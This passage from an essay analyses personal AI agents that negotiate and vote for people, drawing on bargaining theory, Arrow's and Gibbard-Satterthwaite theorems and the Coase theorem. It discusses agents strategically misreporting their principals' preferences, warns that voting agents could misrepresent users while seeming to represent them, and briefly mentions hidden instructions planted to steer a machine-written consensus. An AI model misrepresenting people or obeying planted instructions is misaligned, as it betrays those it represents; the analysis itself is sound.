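A voluntary deal also limits how much a cleverer opponent can take. If the fruit picker's agent can recognise when a loan is worse than no loan, the bank can't gain by offering her such a loan, however good its system is. Her agent doesn't have to match the bank's, as long as it can do the sums, keep her limits secret and avoid being deceived. She loses that protection when she can't walk away, as in a lawsuit or a tax investigation. Kulveit's argument is most convincing in those cases and when large companies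 shape the laws that determine her alternatives.

Kulveit's next premise is about coordination. Suppose a law barred companies from having better agents than everyone else but let them have more of them. A company's agents would share a goal and everything they learned. The agents of 10,000 tenants would serve 10,000 different people. Some of these people would want lower rent, others would want better heating, and many would be happy to let the rest do the work. People could therefore lose influence relative to companies even as their own agents improved.

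Krier's factory example suggests the opposite, because the residents' agents agree on a common price almost at once. Easier coordination might even help scattered people more than companies, which already coordinate through managers and contracts. But the tenants would still disagree with each other, and a landlord's agents could offer some of them a discount to drop out.

Kulveit concludes that people need both their own agents and something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. He doesn't explain how to get such a state. His answer is also partly circular, since the fear behind gradual disempowerment is that states will stop needing their citizens and so stop serving them. The state would have to be secured while voters can still influence it.

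Kulveit hopes personal agents will help "on the margin" and prefers having them to a world in which only companies and states have proper AI representation. So he and Greenblatt disagree about how much of the problem would remain. Kulveit has another objection, about where people's preferences come from, that doesn't depend on some agents being stronger than others.

### What people would have to bargain with

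Readers of Greenblatt's post raised more practical objections. One was that personal agents would arrive too late to help. While AI still needs skilled direction, corporate lawyers and government departments would get more out of it than a worker with little time or expertise. By the time it no longer needs that direction, the worker would already have lost his influence.

This leaves out the possibility that AI helps unskilled people before it replaces them. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies in which AI tools made less experienced staff more productive, though they doubt this would continue once agents run whole workflows. Project Deal also suggests that people can get a useful agent from a ten-minute interview, although its participants worked for an AI company. There may well be a period when personal agents are good enough to help people and AI has not yet replaced them, but nobody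 knows how long it would last.

The reader who asked who would pay for the agents also doubts that a central system for supplying them could avoid capture. A government might insist that every agent obey the law before its principal, which would sound reasonable, but it could then rewrite the law. The reader expects everyone in power to try to dismantle the system. Another reader replies that those in power, such as parties, companies and agencies, want different things, and that some would defend the system against others. This is a fair reply for countries where power changes hands, but much less reassuring for a one-party state.

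The hardest objection is that some people would have nothing to bargain with. Even a perfect negotiator needs something that the other side wants or fears to lose. If robots do a person's job better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what that person's agent could offer an employer.

Greenblatt's answer relies on the power people already have, such as their savings and votes. An agent could stop someone from selling a house for too little or voting for a party that planned to abolish his pension. But this mostly preserves the existing distribution of power. If every agent earned its principal 5% a year, someone with £100,000 would get £5,000 and someone with £1,000 would get £50. The fruit picker, who owns little more than a car, would depend mainly on her vote and her legal rights. Her agent can help her use them, but only while the state still honours them.

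Public provision would at least give her an agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which treats access to AI agents as a requirement of justice because people need it whatever their goals are. Everyone would be entitled to a useful agent, even if some people had better agents or more of them. The state could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. A single government provider might weaken competition and lock people in, so Krier's vouchers may be safer, since people could switch providers if an agent served them badly.

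Governments could also require companies to give the public access to strong models. Greenblatt's interoperability rule would let other firms retrain them, but one reader points out that this doesn't help if AI companies keep their best models for themselves. More frequent releases, which Greenblatt also favours, would narrow the gap between those models and the public ones.

Another idea is to have agents deal only with others of similar capability, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for credentials that would ensure this. Two neighbours selling each other furniture might accept that. A bank probably wouldn't use a weaker system for poorer customers unless a law required it, and regulators would struggle to decide which agents were equal. Liang and Xu's results show that the same model can be strong as a buyer and weak as a seller. *The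 Agentic Web* leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than existing kinds of inequality, and predicts that agents will reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

People could also pool their resources, as workers do in unions. If 50,000 farm workers each paid £2 a month, their union would have £100,000 a month to spend on agents. It could compare offers from hundreds of farms, which no single worker's agent would see, and tell members when a farm was underpaying. It could also threaten a strike. Tenants' associations and consumer groups could bargain over rents and loans in the same way. This is probably the best reply to Kulveit's point about coordination, because the members agree in advance to act together.

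Pooling has drawbacks. The union's agent would answer to thousands of members and might neglect a worker who cared more about school hours than pay. Competition law can also treat self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel, even where employees have the right to bargain together. And a strike no longer threatens the farms once they can pick fruit without people, though members could still vote and sue as a group.

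### Which gaps money could close

Liang and Xu found that mid-range models almost eliminated loss-making contracts, so people may not need the best model to avoid the worst deals. Publicly subsidising a competent agent would probably protect people more per pound than trying to match the banks' agents. The state would have to keep raising the standard of the subsidised agents as the banks' agents improved.

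Getting equally good prices would be harder. Suppose a better agent costs an extra £100 a year and saves 2% on negotiated purchases. A household that negotiates £20,000 of purchases a year would save £400 and come out £300 ahead. A household that negotiates only £3,000 would save £60 and lose £40 overall. Poorer households could therefore be right to keep the weaker agent even if they could afford the better one. A subsidy would change that, but sellers could respond by upgrading their own agents. Both sides might then spend more on agents and end up with roughly the same prices as before.

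More money wouldn't give one person a bank's records of millions of earlier loans. A union or consumer group could build a smaller record from its members' deals, or a law could make lenders publish the terms they offer. People also can't buy a model that an AI company or a government keeps for itself, so closing that gap would take a rule about releasing such models.

Some disadvantages have little to do with the agent. Someone who needs a car by Monday will pay more than someone who can wait, and a few hundred pounds in savings may help that buyer more than a better negotiator. If farms stop needing the fruit picker, her agent could still find her benefits, appeal if she is refused and help her campaign for a minimum income. Whether she gets that income would depend on whether the government has a reason to listen to her other than needing her work.

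## Combining many people's wishes by vote

The fruit picker may have little to offer a bank or an employer, but her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Some researchers therefore want personal agents to vote as well as negotiate. Voting is a form of aggregation, a procedure that turns many people's wishes into one outcome. Even if every agent's model of its principal were perfect, someone would still have to choose the procedure, and that choice can decide who wins.

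### Proposals for voting agents

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how societies use knowledge, proposed augmented democracy in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. A party offers voters a bundle of policies, which saves them from judging each one but makes them accept some they dislike. A voter might want one party's tax policy and another's bus policy. If every citizen had a software agent to judge proposals, each citizen could support a different mix of policies.

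Electing a single AI to listen to everyone is a different idea from augmented democracy, and it has won few votes. In the Japanese city of Tama, a candidate billed as an AI mayor got 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that each citizen's agent vote on every bill. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the agent and could step in at any time. Lavi would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change, because the public can be manipulated and people who bear no responsibility for a decision may answer on a whim. The most serious problem is that only people in power could set up the system, and they would then have to give that power away. Lavi's only answer is that even a slight chance of success is worth taking.

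Lavi suggests, less convincingly, that people may not need political anonymity once power is spread among them. But the secret ballot also protects people from employers, relatives and vote buyers. If an agent could show how it had voted, a buyer could demand proof before paying.

### How well models predict votes

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early trial with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a public website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

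The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. However, all six were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education than for others. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis reprints the study, adds that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's answer, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

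The trial tested how well the models could guess a person's votes from only a few facts about them. A personal agent should have more information to work from. Park and colleagues built simulations of people from long interviews, but those simulations answered survey questions and didn't fill in ballots.

How often a model's votes match a person's depends heavily on the form of the ballot. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had models vote on behalf of people in American national elections and in a 2023 vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. Their paper, since revised to include models such as DeepSeek R1, reports that the models' choices agreed with people's 84.5% of the time when there were two candidates. Agreement was only 5.7% in the Aarau vote, where people distributed points among many projects, and 28% in a survey held before that vote.

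In Aarau, the models' combined results matched the real voters' results much more closely than their individual ballots matched the real ballots. Under two proportional voting rules, the projects that won with the models' ballots agreed with the real winners about 70% of the time. One of these rules, equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With £50,000 and 250 voters, each voter has £200, so 20 supporters can fund a £4,000 project.

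Cheap projects can therefore win under many different sets of ballots. Even with 80% of Aarau's voters missing, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. This stability protects the outcome from agents' mistakes, but it arises partly because any one person's vote has little effect on the result.

### Voting for people who are absent

Low turnout is the best argument for voting agents, because an absent person without one has no vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 voters who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Fourteen belonged to a majority with similar tastes and six to a minority. Most of the voting rules gave more influence to people who had lost in earlier rounds.

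Absences interfere with such rules. One rule treats absent voters as dissatisfied and increases their weight every round they miss, so they return with more influence than people who voted each time. Shah and colleagues gave each absent voter an agent that used the person's past ballots to estimate how much they cared about features such as cost. With these agents, influence was spread about as evenly as with full turnout, and voters waited about as long between results they liked. This held until the chance of a voter being absent passed 50%, after which the agents had too few ballots to learn from.

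The simulation favoured the agents in several ways. Preferences never changed, majority and minority voters were equally likely to be absent, and voters chose by the same kind of formula that the agents used to predict their choices. A real fruit picker might miss every vote during the harvest, when the issues that matter most to her come up.

Shah and colleagues also report that agents rarely produced an outcome that would not have won without them. But the researchers count an outcome as preserved if it matches either the result with full turnout or the result without the absent voters, so agents that had no effect would get a perfect score. The results on influence and waiting times are better evidence that the agents helped.

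Majumdar and colleagues tested the idea on real ballots. They used survey answers to find Aarau voters with little interest in politics, few digital skills or little trust in institutions, since such people often abstain. They removed these voters' ballots and had models vote in their place. Removing the ballots had changed which projects won, and the models' votes restored some of the original winners. The recovery was up to 50% greater for the voters with little interest in politics than for voters chosen at random.

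However, everyone in the data had voted, so real abstainers might be harder to predict. Majumdar and colleagues also exclude people who abstain deliberately, for whom a loyal agent would presumably abstain too.

### Perfect agents and no clear winner

A small choice about how to count votes can reverse a result. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents for people who own shares through investment funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Each agent would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal, and the fund would weight the estimates by the size of each person's investment. It could add up the probabilities directly or first round each one to a yes or a no.

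Suppose three investors own 60%, 20% and 20% of a fund, and their agents estimate the chances that they support a proposal at 40%, 90% and 90%, respectively. Weighting these probabilities by ownership and adding them gives 60% support, but rounding each one to a yes or no first gives 40%. If the fund votes with the majority, the two methods lead to opposite votes. This difference would disappear if the agents were certain of the investors' wishes.

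A town can afford one of three projects, and three residents rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Buses | Library | Pool |
| Fruit picker | Library | Pool | Buses |
| Nurse | Pool | Buses | Library |

Two of the three prefer the buses to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the buses. Whichever project the town chooses, a majority would rather have a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

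If the council votes first between the buses and the library, and then between the winner and the pool, the pool wins. If it starts with the library and the pool, the buses win, and if it starts with the pool and the buses, the library wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore determines the result, even though every agent has reported its principal's wishes exactly.

Jarrett and colleagues define a representative in terms of a given procedure for combining people's wishes, so their definition can't determine which procedure to use. As an example, they mention a procedure that picks the outcome with the highest average payoff. A town could instead pick the outcome that is best for whoever would be worst off.

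The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority votes. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, with at least two of them, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
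- The result is a complete and consistent ranking. It compares every pair of options, allowing ties, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where voters place other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference.

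Majority votes between pairs of options break the second condition, as the town's cycle shows. A system that awards points for first and second places breaks the fourth, because moving the pool up or down a ballot can change whether the buses beat the library. Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives everyone's true ranking, so more accurate agents can't avoid its conclusion.

### Loyal agents that misreport

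An agent may also have a reason to misreport the true ranking. Suppose the council votes first between the buses and the library, and then between the winner and the pool. If all the agents are honest, the pool wins, which is the electrician's last choice. If his agent falsely reports that he prefers the library to the buses, the library, his second choice, wins both votes by two to one.

Under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from any combination of reported rankings, without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular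 voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Most people don't have the time or information to exploit this, because they would need to know how others were going to vote and then work out the best response. An agent could do both overnight if it had a model that was good at predicting votes.

If every voter has such an agent, the vote can produce a result nobody wants. Suppose 90 people vote on the buses, the library, the pool and a statue of the mayor, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Thirty-two people rank the first three options as the electrician does, 29 as the fruit picker does and 29 as the nurse does. All 90 rank the statue last. If everyone votes honestly, the buses get 183 points, the library 180, the pool 177 and the statue none.

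The library could win if four of its supporters' agents ranked the statue second, because each would push the buses from third place to last. The other agents have similar reasons to rank the statue above the main rivals to their principals' favorites. If all 90 rank it second, it wins with 180 points, and the buses come next with 125.

Better agents might foresee this and hold back, but each would have to guess how far the others would go. People whose agents guessed badly, or reported honestly while others didn't, would lose influence. A gap between strong and weak agents would then affect voting too, where everyone is supposed to count equally.

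A similar problem arises when one machine serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger and colleagues (2020) extend the assistance game to a robot whose principals want different things. The robot learns from what people do, so a person can mislead it by exaggerating. In the version they study most closely, people first make choices for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. To mislead the robot, people have to make worse choices for themselves in the first stage, which discourages them from exaggerating.

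For example, suppose a man pretends to want curry every night. He loses 2 points for each dinner while the robot watches, and gains 1 point for each dinner it then cooks for the whole house. If the robot watches five dinners and cooks 30, he loses 10 points and gains 30. If it watches 20 dinners before cooking 30, he loses 40 points and gains only 30, so pretending is no longer worthwhile. An agent that only submits a ranking faces no such loss, because it can submit a false ranking as easily as a true one.

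### Ways around the theorems

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to collect scores instead of rankings. Suppose the three residents score the projects out of 10:

| | Buses | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Fruit picker | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Nurse | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 19 |

The cycle disappears, and the pool wins because the fruit picker likes it almost as much as the library. Unlike rankings, scores show how strongly people feel. But adding them up assumes that a 10 means as much to the electrician as to the nurse, and an agent that knows only one of them well can't tell whether that's true.

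Agents can exaggerate scores too. If the electrician's agent raises his score for the library to 10, the library beats the pool 20 to 19. Gibbard proved a version of the theorem that covers scores as well as rankings. Scoring is also harder for agents than ranking, and the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested did worst when they had to distribute points among many projects.

Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's ideal then beats every alternative. Suppose five residents want annual bus taxes of £0, £20, £40, £60 and £100. If the town adopts the middle reported figure, £40, no agent gains by lying. If the agent for the resident who wants £60 reports £100, the tax stays at £40. If it reports less than £40, the tax moves further from what she wants.

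This rule works well for setting a tax or a speed limit, but a bus route, a library and a pool can't be placed in order along a line. Augmented democracy might produce more choices like these, because it breaks up the parties' bundles. Lavi's agents would avoid both theorems within each vote, since they would vote for or against one bill at a time. But one majority could approve the buses, another could approve the library, and a third could reject the tax that pays for them.

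Agents could also look for a statement that most people can accept, as in the consensus-finding experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents do this for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions in debates on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose consensus statements, which all the agents then rank. The Schulze method picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs and, if there is a cycle, roughly, overriding the narrowest majorities. For the town's projects, this method would give a three-way tie because all three majorities are the same size.

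Low and colleagues compared the site's winning statements from ten debates with statements from nine other methods. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the users. In clear-cut judgements, one model chose the site's statements over a simple AI summary 62% of the time, and the other 93% of the time. But the site's statements were vague, scoring only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them.

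Low and colleagues told an AI to write specific statements, which scored 3.9 and 2.9 for practicality. They conclude that specific statements represent people less well. The evidence is mixed, because one judge rated these statements much less representative than the simple summary and the other rated them much more representative. No users judged the statements.

Gudiño-Rosero tried something similar with agents based on the records of Swiss members of parliament. The agents' joint statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly in left-wing and centre parties. The thesis also examines how someone can push a machine-written consensus in one direction by hiding instructions to the model in an opinion.

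Under some voting rules, working out how to gain by misreporting one's preferences can take an impractical amount of computing, as the computer scientists John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989. Their result applies to the hardest cases, and ordinary elections are often easier to manipulate. The difficulty is also a weak defence against agents that are good at computing.

A large electorate probably offers more protection, since a single false ballot among millions is hardly worth submitting. But a company whose agents served a million voters could build the same tactic into every agent. If officials instead drew one ballot at random and adopted its first choice, nobody could gain by lying, though the town would sometimes have to accept a choice that almost nobody else wanted.

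A law could also require agents to report honestly how the people they represent rank the options, and officials could inspect the software. But then the electrician could gain by lying to his own agent, which would leave it with less accurate information about him for everything else it does.

### People and animals without agents

Some people affected by a vote can't instruct an agent. A four-year-old has wishes but no opinion on pensions, so adults would have to decide what her agent should aim for. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes for their children. A parent's agent could easily cast the child's vote, but that might just count the parent's opinion twice.

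People who haven't been born can't answer an agent's questions or correct its mistakes, and today's decisions affect who they will be. It is also unclear how many votes they should have. If every future person had one, they would outnumber everyone alive, and whoever designed their agents would control every decision. But without any votes for future people, a town could borrow money to build a pool and leave them the debt.

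Animals have preferences that an agent could learn about. A researcher can offer a hen two kinds of flooring and see which she uses. But the hen can't explain her choice or object to how the agent votes for her.

An agent that voted on behalf of children, future people or animals would be a trustee they could never dismiss. It might be safer to protect them by limiting what any vote can decide, as Lavi proposes for basic principles, than to give them votes that other people control.

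Adults who don't want an agent could lose out as well. If agents vote on hundreds of bills a year, someone who reads each bill and votes in person will miss most decisions.

### Votes cast without attention

People may also pay little attention to how their agents vote. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through Habermolt's own agents, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site emails users something to check every week. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders, so part of the ranking may reflect nobody's opinion. Low and colleagues warn that agents could misrepresent people while giving the appearance of broad participation.

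If the purpose of a vote is to find out what people want, a vote that an agent casts without the citizen's attention is as accurate as the agent's prediction of what the citizen wants. But voting is also how people take part in governing themselves and share responsibility for the result, and an agent can't do that for someone who doesn't know the vote is happening. Members of parliament also vote without their constituents' attention, but citizens chose them, can hear them argue in public and can vote them out. An agent would have a similar claim to authority if the citizen had chosen it for a particular kind of decision, could see how it voted and could dismiss it.

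Many people will not give even that much attention. When the fund manager Vanguard let some investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues see this as a reason to try agents, but they worry that investors would become even less engaged and eventually less able to judge the decisions themselves. They also suggest that agents could one day vote as investors would with more time and knowledge. Such agents would be trustees, and would have the bias towards a model's own opinions that Fulay and colleagues found.

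A council could count confirmed and unconfirmed votes separately. Suppose 1,500 of a town's 10,000 voters check their agents' votes on the bus tax, and 55% of them vote no. The agents of the other 8,500 vote yes by 60% to 40%. The tax passes with almost 58% of the vote, although most of the people who considered it themselves were against it. The council could publish both totals and hold an ordinary ballot whenever the two produced different results.

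## Combining many people's wishes by bargaining

A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how much a person cares. A woman who can't sleep because of the factory next door has one vote on noise limits, the same as someone across town who never hears it. If she could bargain with the factory, she could pay for quiet or accept some noise in return for money. Personal agents could make thousands of such deals without taking up her time. The results would depend on how the agents bargained and on the rights and money each person started with.

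### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 on top of its other costs. The liability rule affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

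Coase also points out that the harm is reciprocal. Letting the cattle roam harms the farmer, but restraining them harms the cattle-raiser, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. If both know who holds which rights and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach the arrangement that produces the most value.

Economists call this the Coase theorem, although they disagree about what exactly it claims. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, divides it into two claims. The first is that if people are rational and there are no transaction costs, the outcome will be efficient whoever holds the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient if no further deal could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The second is that, under further conditions, the outcome will also be the same whoever starts with the rights. Roughly, an extra pound must be worth the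 same to everyone, and a lack of money must not limit what people can offer.

Transaction costs include finding the people to deal with, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Coase called their absence "a very unrealistic assumption". He thought that when a factory's smoke affected a vast number of people, direct government regulation might be the better solution.

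### A price on diesel fumes

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) assumes that AI agents could remove most of these costs. In one of its examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery lorries use. The family's agent asks each lorry for a "clean air fee", and the lorry's agent works out whether paying the street's residents is cheaper than taking another route. Suppose using the street saves a lorry £1.50. If 20 households ask for 5p each, its agent pays £1 and the lorry drives through. If the child's family asks for £1 instead, the total rises to £1.95 and the lorry takes another route.

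Everyone's agents could also drop their fees to clear the road for a neighbour in labour who needed to get to hospital. Taxi drivers could pay to cut through a London neighbourhood that now bans taxis at certain times. A health insurer's agent could offer someone a lower premium if her agent steered her away from sugary food.

Krier leaves several jobs to the state. Courts would have to make the haulage company pay if it agreed to the fee and then refused. The state would also define property and contract rights, punish crime and protect constitutional rights. It would have to stop anyone planning to release a dangerous pathogen, because no one should bargain with such a person.

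For some community matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier wants agents to cast equal votes instead of offering money. But elsewhere in the essay he lets a developer put up an ugly building if the residents accept his price. A town would have to decide in advance which method applied, since the developer would prefer the market and residents who outnumbered him would probably prefer a vote.

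### The factory and its neighbour

Suppose a factory gains £100 a night from running a noisy machine. A neighbour would want at least £150 a night to put up with the noise, but she has only £60 to spend. Both sides have loyal, equally skilled agents, and negotiating is free.

If the factory has the right to make noise, it won't stop for less than £100. She can offer only £60, so the noise continues. If she has the right to quiet, the factory will offer at most £100 and she won't accept less than £150, so the noise stops. With £120 to spend, she could get quiet under either rule, but at very different prices:

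| Neighbour's money | Factory holds the right | Neighbour holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | Noise continues | Noise stops, and she pays nothing |
| £120 | Noise stops, and she pays £100 to £120 | Noise stops, and she pays nothing |

When she has £60, both outcomes are efficient because neither leaves room for another deal. Yet if the factory holds the right, she suffers £150 of harm so that it can gain £100. Although the bargaining has worked as well as it can, her values are overridden because she is poor. The second part of Medema's theorem excludes this case because her lack of money limits what she can offer.

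Krier accepts that wealth affects the result. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, so whoever starts with a right is likely to keep it. Krier therefore calls the first allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from the rights that courts have established over centuries and let democratic politics change them.

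That is a reasonable starting point for noise and smoke, where courts have long experience, but it offers less guidance for automated decision loops. If a bank has the right to use the fruit picker's location history, she must pay it to stop, but if the right is hers, the bank must pay her. If the bank gains £100 from the data, and she values her privacy at £150 but has only £60, the result depends on the law, as it does with the noise. The bank uses the data if it holds the right, because she can't pay it £100, but not if she holds the right, because she would want at least £150.

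Krier hopes that coalitions of agents will help poor neighbourhoods, which polluters now find easier to exploit than rich ones. The residents would at least get paid. But people who need cash will accept less for the same pollution, so polluting poor neighbourhoods would still be cheapest.

Threats are another problem. Coase noticed that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay him to reduce it. He thought this wouldn't change the herd's eventual size, but it can change who ends up with the money. If hauliers had the right to use any street, an agent could announce a route down 500 streets that its lorry didn't need to use, and collect a payment for staying away from each one.

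### Why free bargaining doesn't make agents honest

So far both sides have known what the noise is worth to the other. In practice each agent would know only its own side's figure. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can prevent worthwhile deals. (Satterthwaite also proved one of the theorems about misreporting in votes.)

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one thing that can't be divided. Each side knows its own value and how likely the other side is to have each possible value. The two ranges of values overlap, so neither can be certain whether a deal would be worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

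- The thing changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- Both sides act in their own interest, which includes misstating their values if that pays.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

For example, suppose the neighbour has the right to quiet and a night's noise would harm her by £40. The factory's gain is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100, and her agent can name one price. If the agent honestly asks for £40, she only breaks even. If it asks for £70, the factory accepts 30% of the time and she gains £30 when it does. Her average gain is then £9, the most any price can give her. But when the factory's gain is between £40 and £70, the two sides miss a deal that could have benefited both.

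Haggling doesn't solve the problem, because the factory's agent also has a reason to understate its gain. Suppose her harm, too, is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100. A deal is then worthwhile half the time. Even the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the factory's gain exceeds her harm by at least £25, which is about 28% of the time. Since the missed deals are the least valuable ones, the two sides still get about 84% of the total possible gain.

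Making negotiation quick and easy doesn't remove the loss. Two agents could exchange a million messages in a minute, but they could send false ones as easily as true ones. Slow and expensive bargaining can reveal more, as when a union shows how much it wants a pay rise by staying on strike for six weeks. A loyal agent also wouldn't disclose everything. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, suggest that agents may hold back some information about their users to get better prices.

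A defender of Coase could reply that private information is itself a transaction cost. That saves the theorem but reduces it to little more than the claim that people will make every worthwhile deal unless something stops them. Medema notes that critics have called the theorem a tautology. Krier's proposal would still have to deal with the cost of private information.

Competition reduces the problem. A fruit picker choosing among hundreds of similar used cars doesn't need to know each seller's lowest price, because a seller who asks too much will lose her to another. But competition doesn't help someone who lives beside a factory, because they can't shop around for a quieter one.

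### When everyone has to agree

Krier's developer needs the consent of every homeowner nearby. Suppose there are 100 of them, each would accept £5,000, and the developer would pay up to £1 million. A deal would leave £500,000 to share. But any homeowner can block the deal, so each homeowner's agent has a reason to ask for more of that money. If ten agents ask for £60,000 each and the other 90 ask for £5,000, the total is £1.05 million and the developer gives up.

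Private information makes agreement harder to reach as groups grow. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a project needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the chance that it goes ahead can fall almost to zero in a large group, even if the project is clearly worthwhile. Using AI agents to bargain faster would not prevent this deadlock.

Krier's first remedy is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer that the developer can take or leave. Krier argues that because everyone gets the same price, overstating your minimum can only prevent a deal, but the homeowner with the highest minimum can gain by overstating it. Suppose three homeowners would accept £4,000, £5,000 and £9,000, and the developer would pay £40,000 in total. To satisfy all three, the common price must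 be at least £9,000. If the third homeowner's agent enters £12,000, the developer pays £36,000 and everyone gets £12,000, including the one who exaggerated. The club could let a large majority accept on everyone's behalf, but that would overrule the minority, as a vote does.

His second remedy is a tax on the price an owner claims, a variation on an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger. At 1%, someone who claimed her home was worth £10 million would owe £100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also burden a widow who truly wouldn't leave her £200,000 house for less than £1 million because she raised her children there. She could pay £10,000 a year to state her true price, or claim a lower one and lose some of her power to refuse.

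Krier would also make any group that blocked a project compensate everyone who lost by its refusal. This would take account of people who need new homes and aren't part of the negotiation. But a group hardly has a right to refuse if it must pay to use it. If the factory's neighbour owed it £100 for every quiet night, her £60 wouldn't cover even one, and the noise would continue despite her supposed right to stop it.

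The opposite problem arises when people have to pay together. Suppose the factory has the right to make noise, and its £150 of harm falls equally on three neighbours who have £60 each. They could buy quiet for about £34 each. Each agent could get a better deal for its principal by claiming that the principal hardly minded the noise and leaving the others to pay, but if all three did this, the noise would continue.

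### Too many offers

Messages that take little effort to send can also swamp their recipients. According to Shahidi and colleagues, many employers report several times more applications than in earlier years, because AI has made applying so easy. Each applicant gains by applying widely, but together they make it harder for an employer to find the right person. An application that took an evening to write also used to show that the applicant wanted the job. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website likewise argues that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals what people really want.

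Negotiations could also go on for much longer. Human bargainers usually want to finish, but an agent needs only computing power to continue. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents might start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation of this congestion, in which AI agents sought tradespeople for customers whose preferences covered six attributes. In a small market, matches improved when a language model interpreted customers' written wishes. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests but the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, so the total number of replies fell by about four-fifths. The net benefit to users dropped by 88%.

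Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss. If 10,000 residents' agents all negotiated with one another, they would form almost 50 million pairs, but each agent could instead post a price in a single message. The simulation is a blog experiment with invented customers, so the size of the collapse doesn't predict what real markets would do. Real providers could also use agents to sort their requests, though the number of plumbers would still limit how much work could be done.

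A charge for each message would discourage spam, though a fee that a landlord barely noticed could stop a poor tenant from applying. Giving every applicant the same number of applications, perhaps 20 a month, might be fairer. An employer would know that each applicant had given up a chance to apply elsewhere, and a rich person's application would carry no more weight than anyone else's.

### What people won't sell

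The factory's neighbour would have accepted money to allow the machine, but more than the factory could pay. Suppose instead that she objects because the machine runs on her holy day, and no sum would change her mind. If she has the right to stop it, her agent can refuse every offer. If the factory has the right to run it, her agent can offer only her £60, and to the factory's agent this looks the same as an offer from someone who mildly dislikes the noise.

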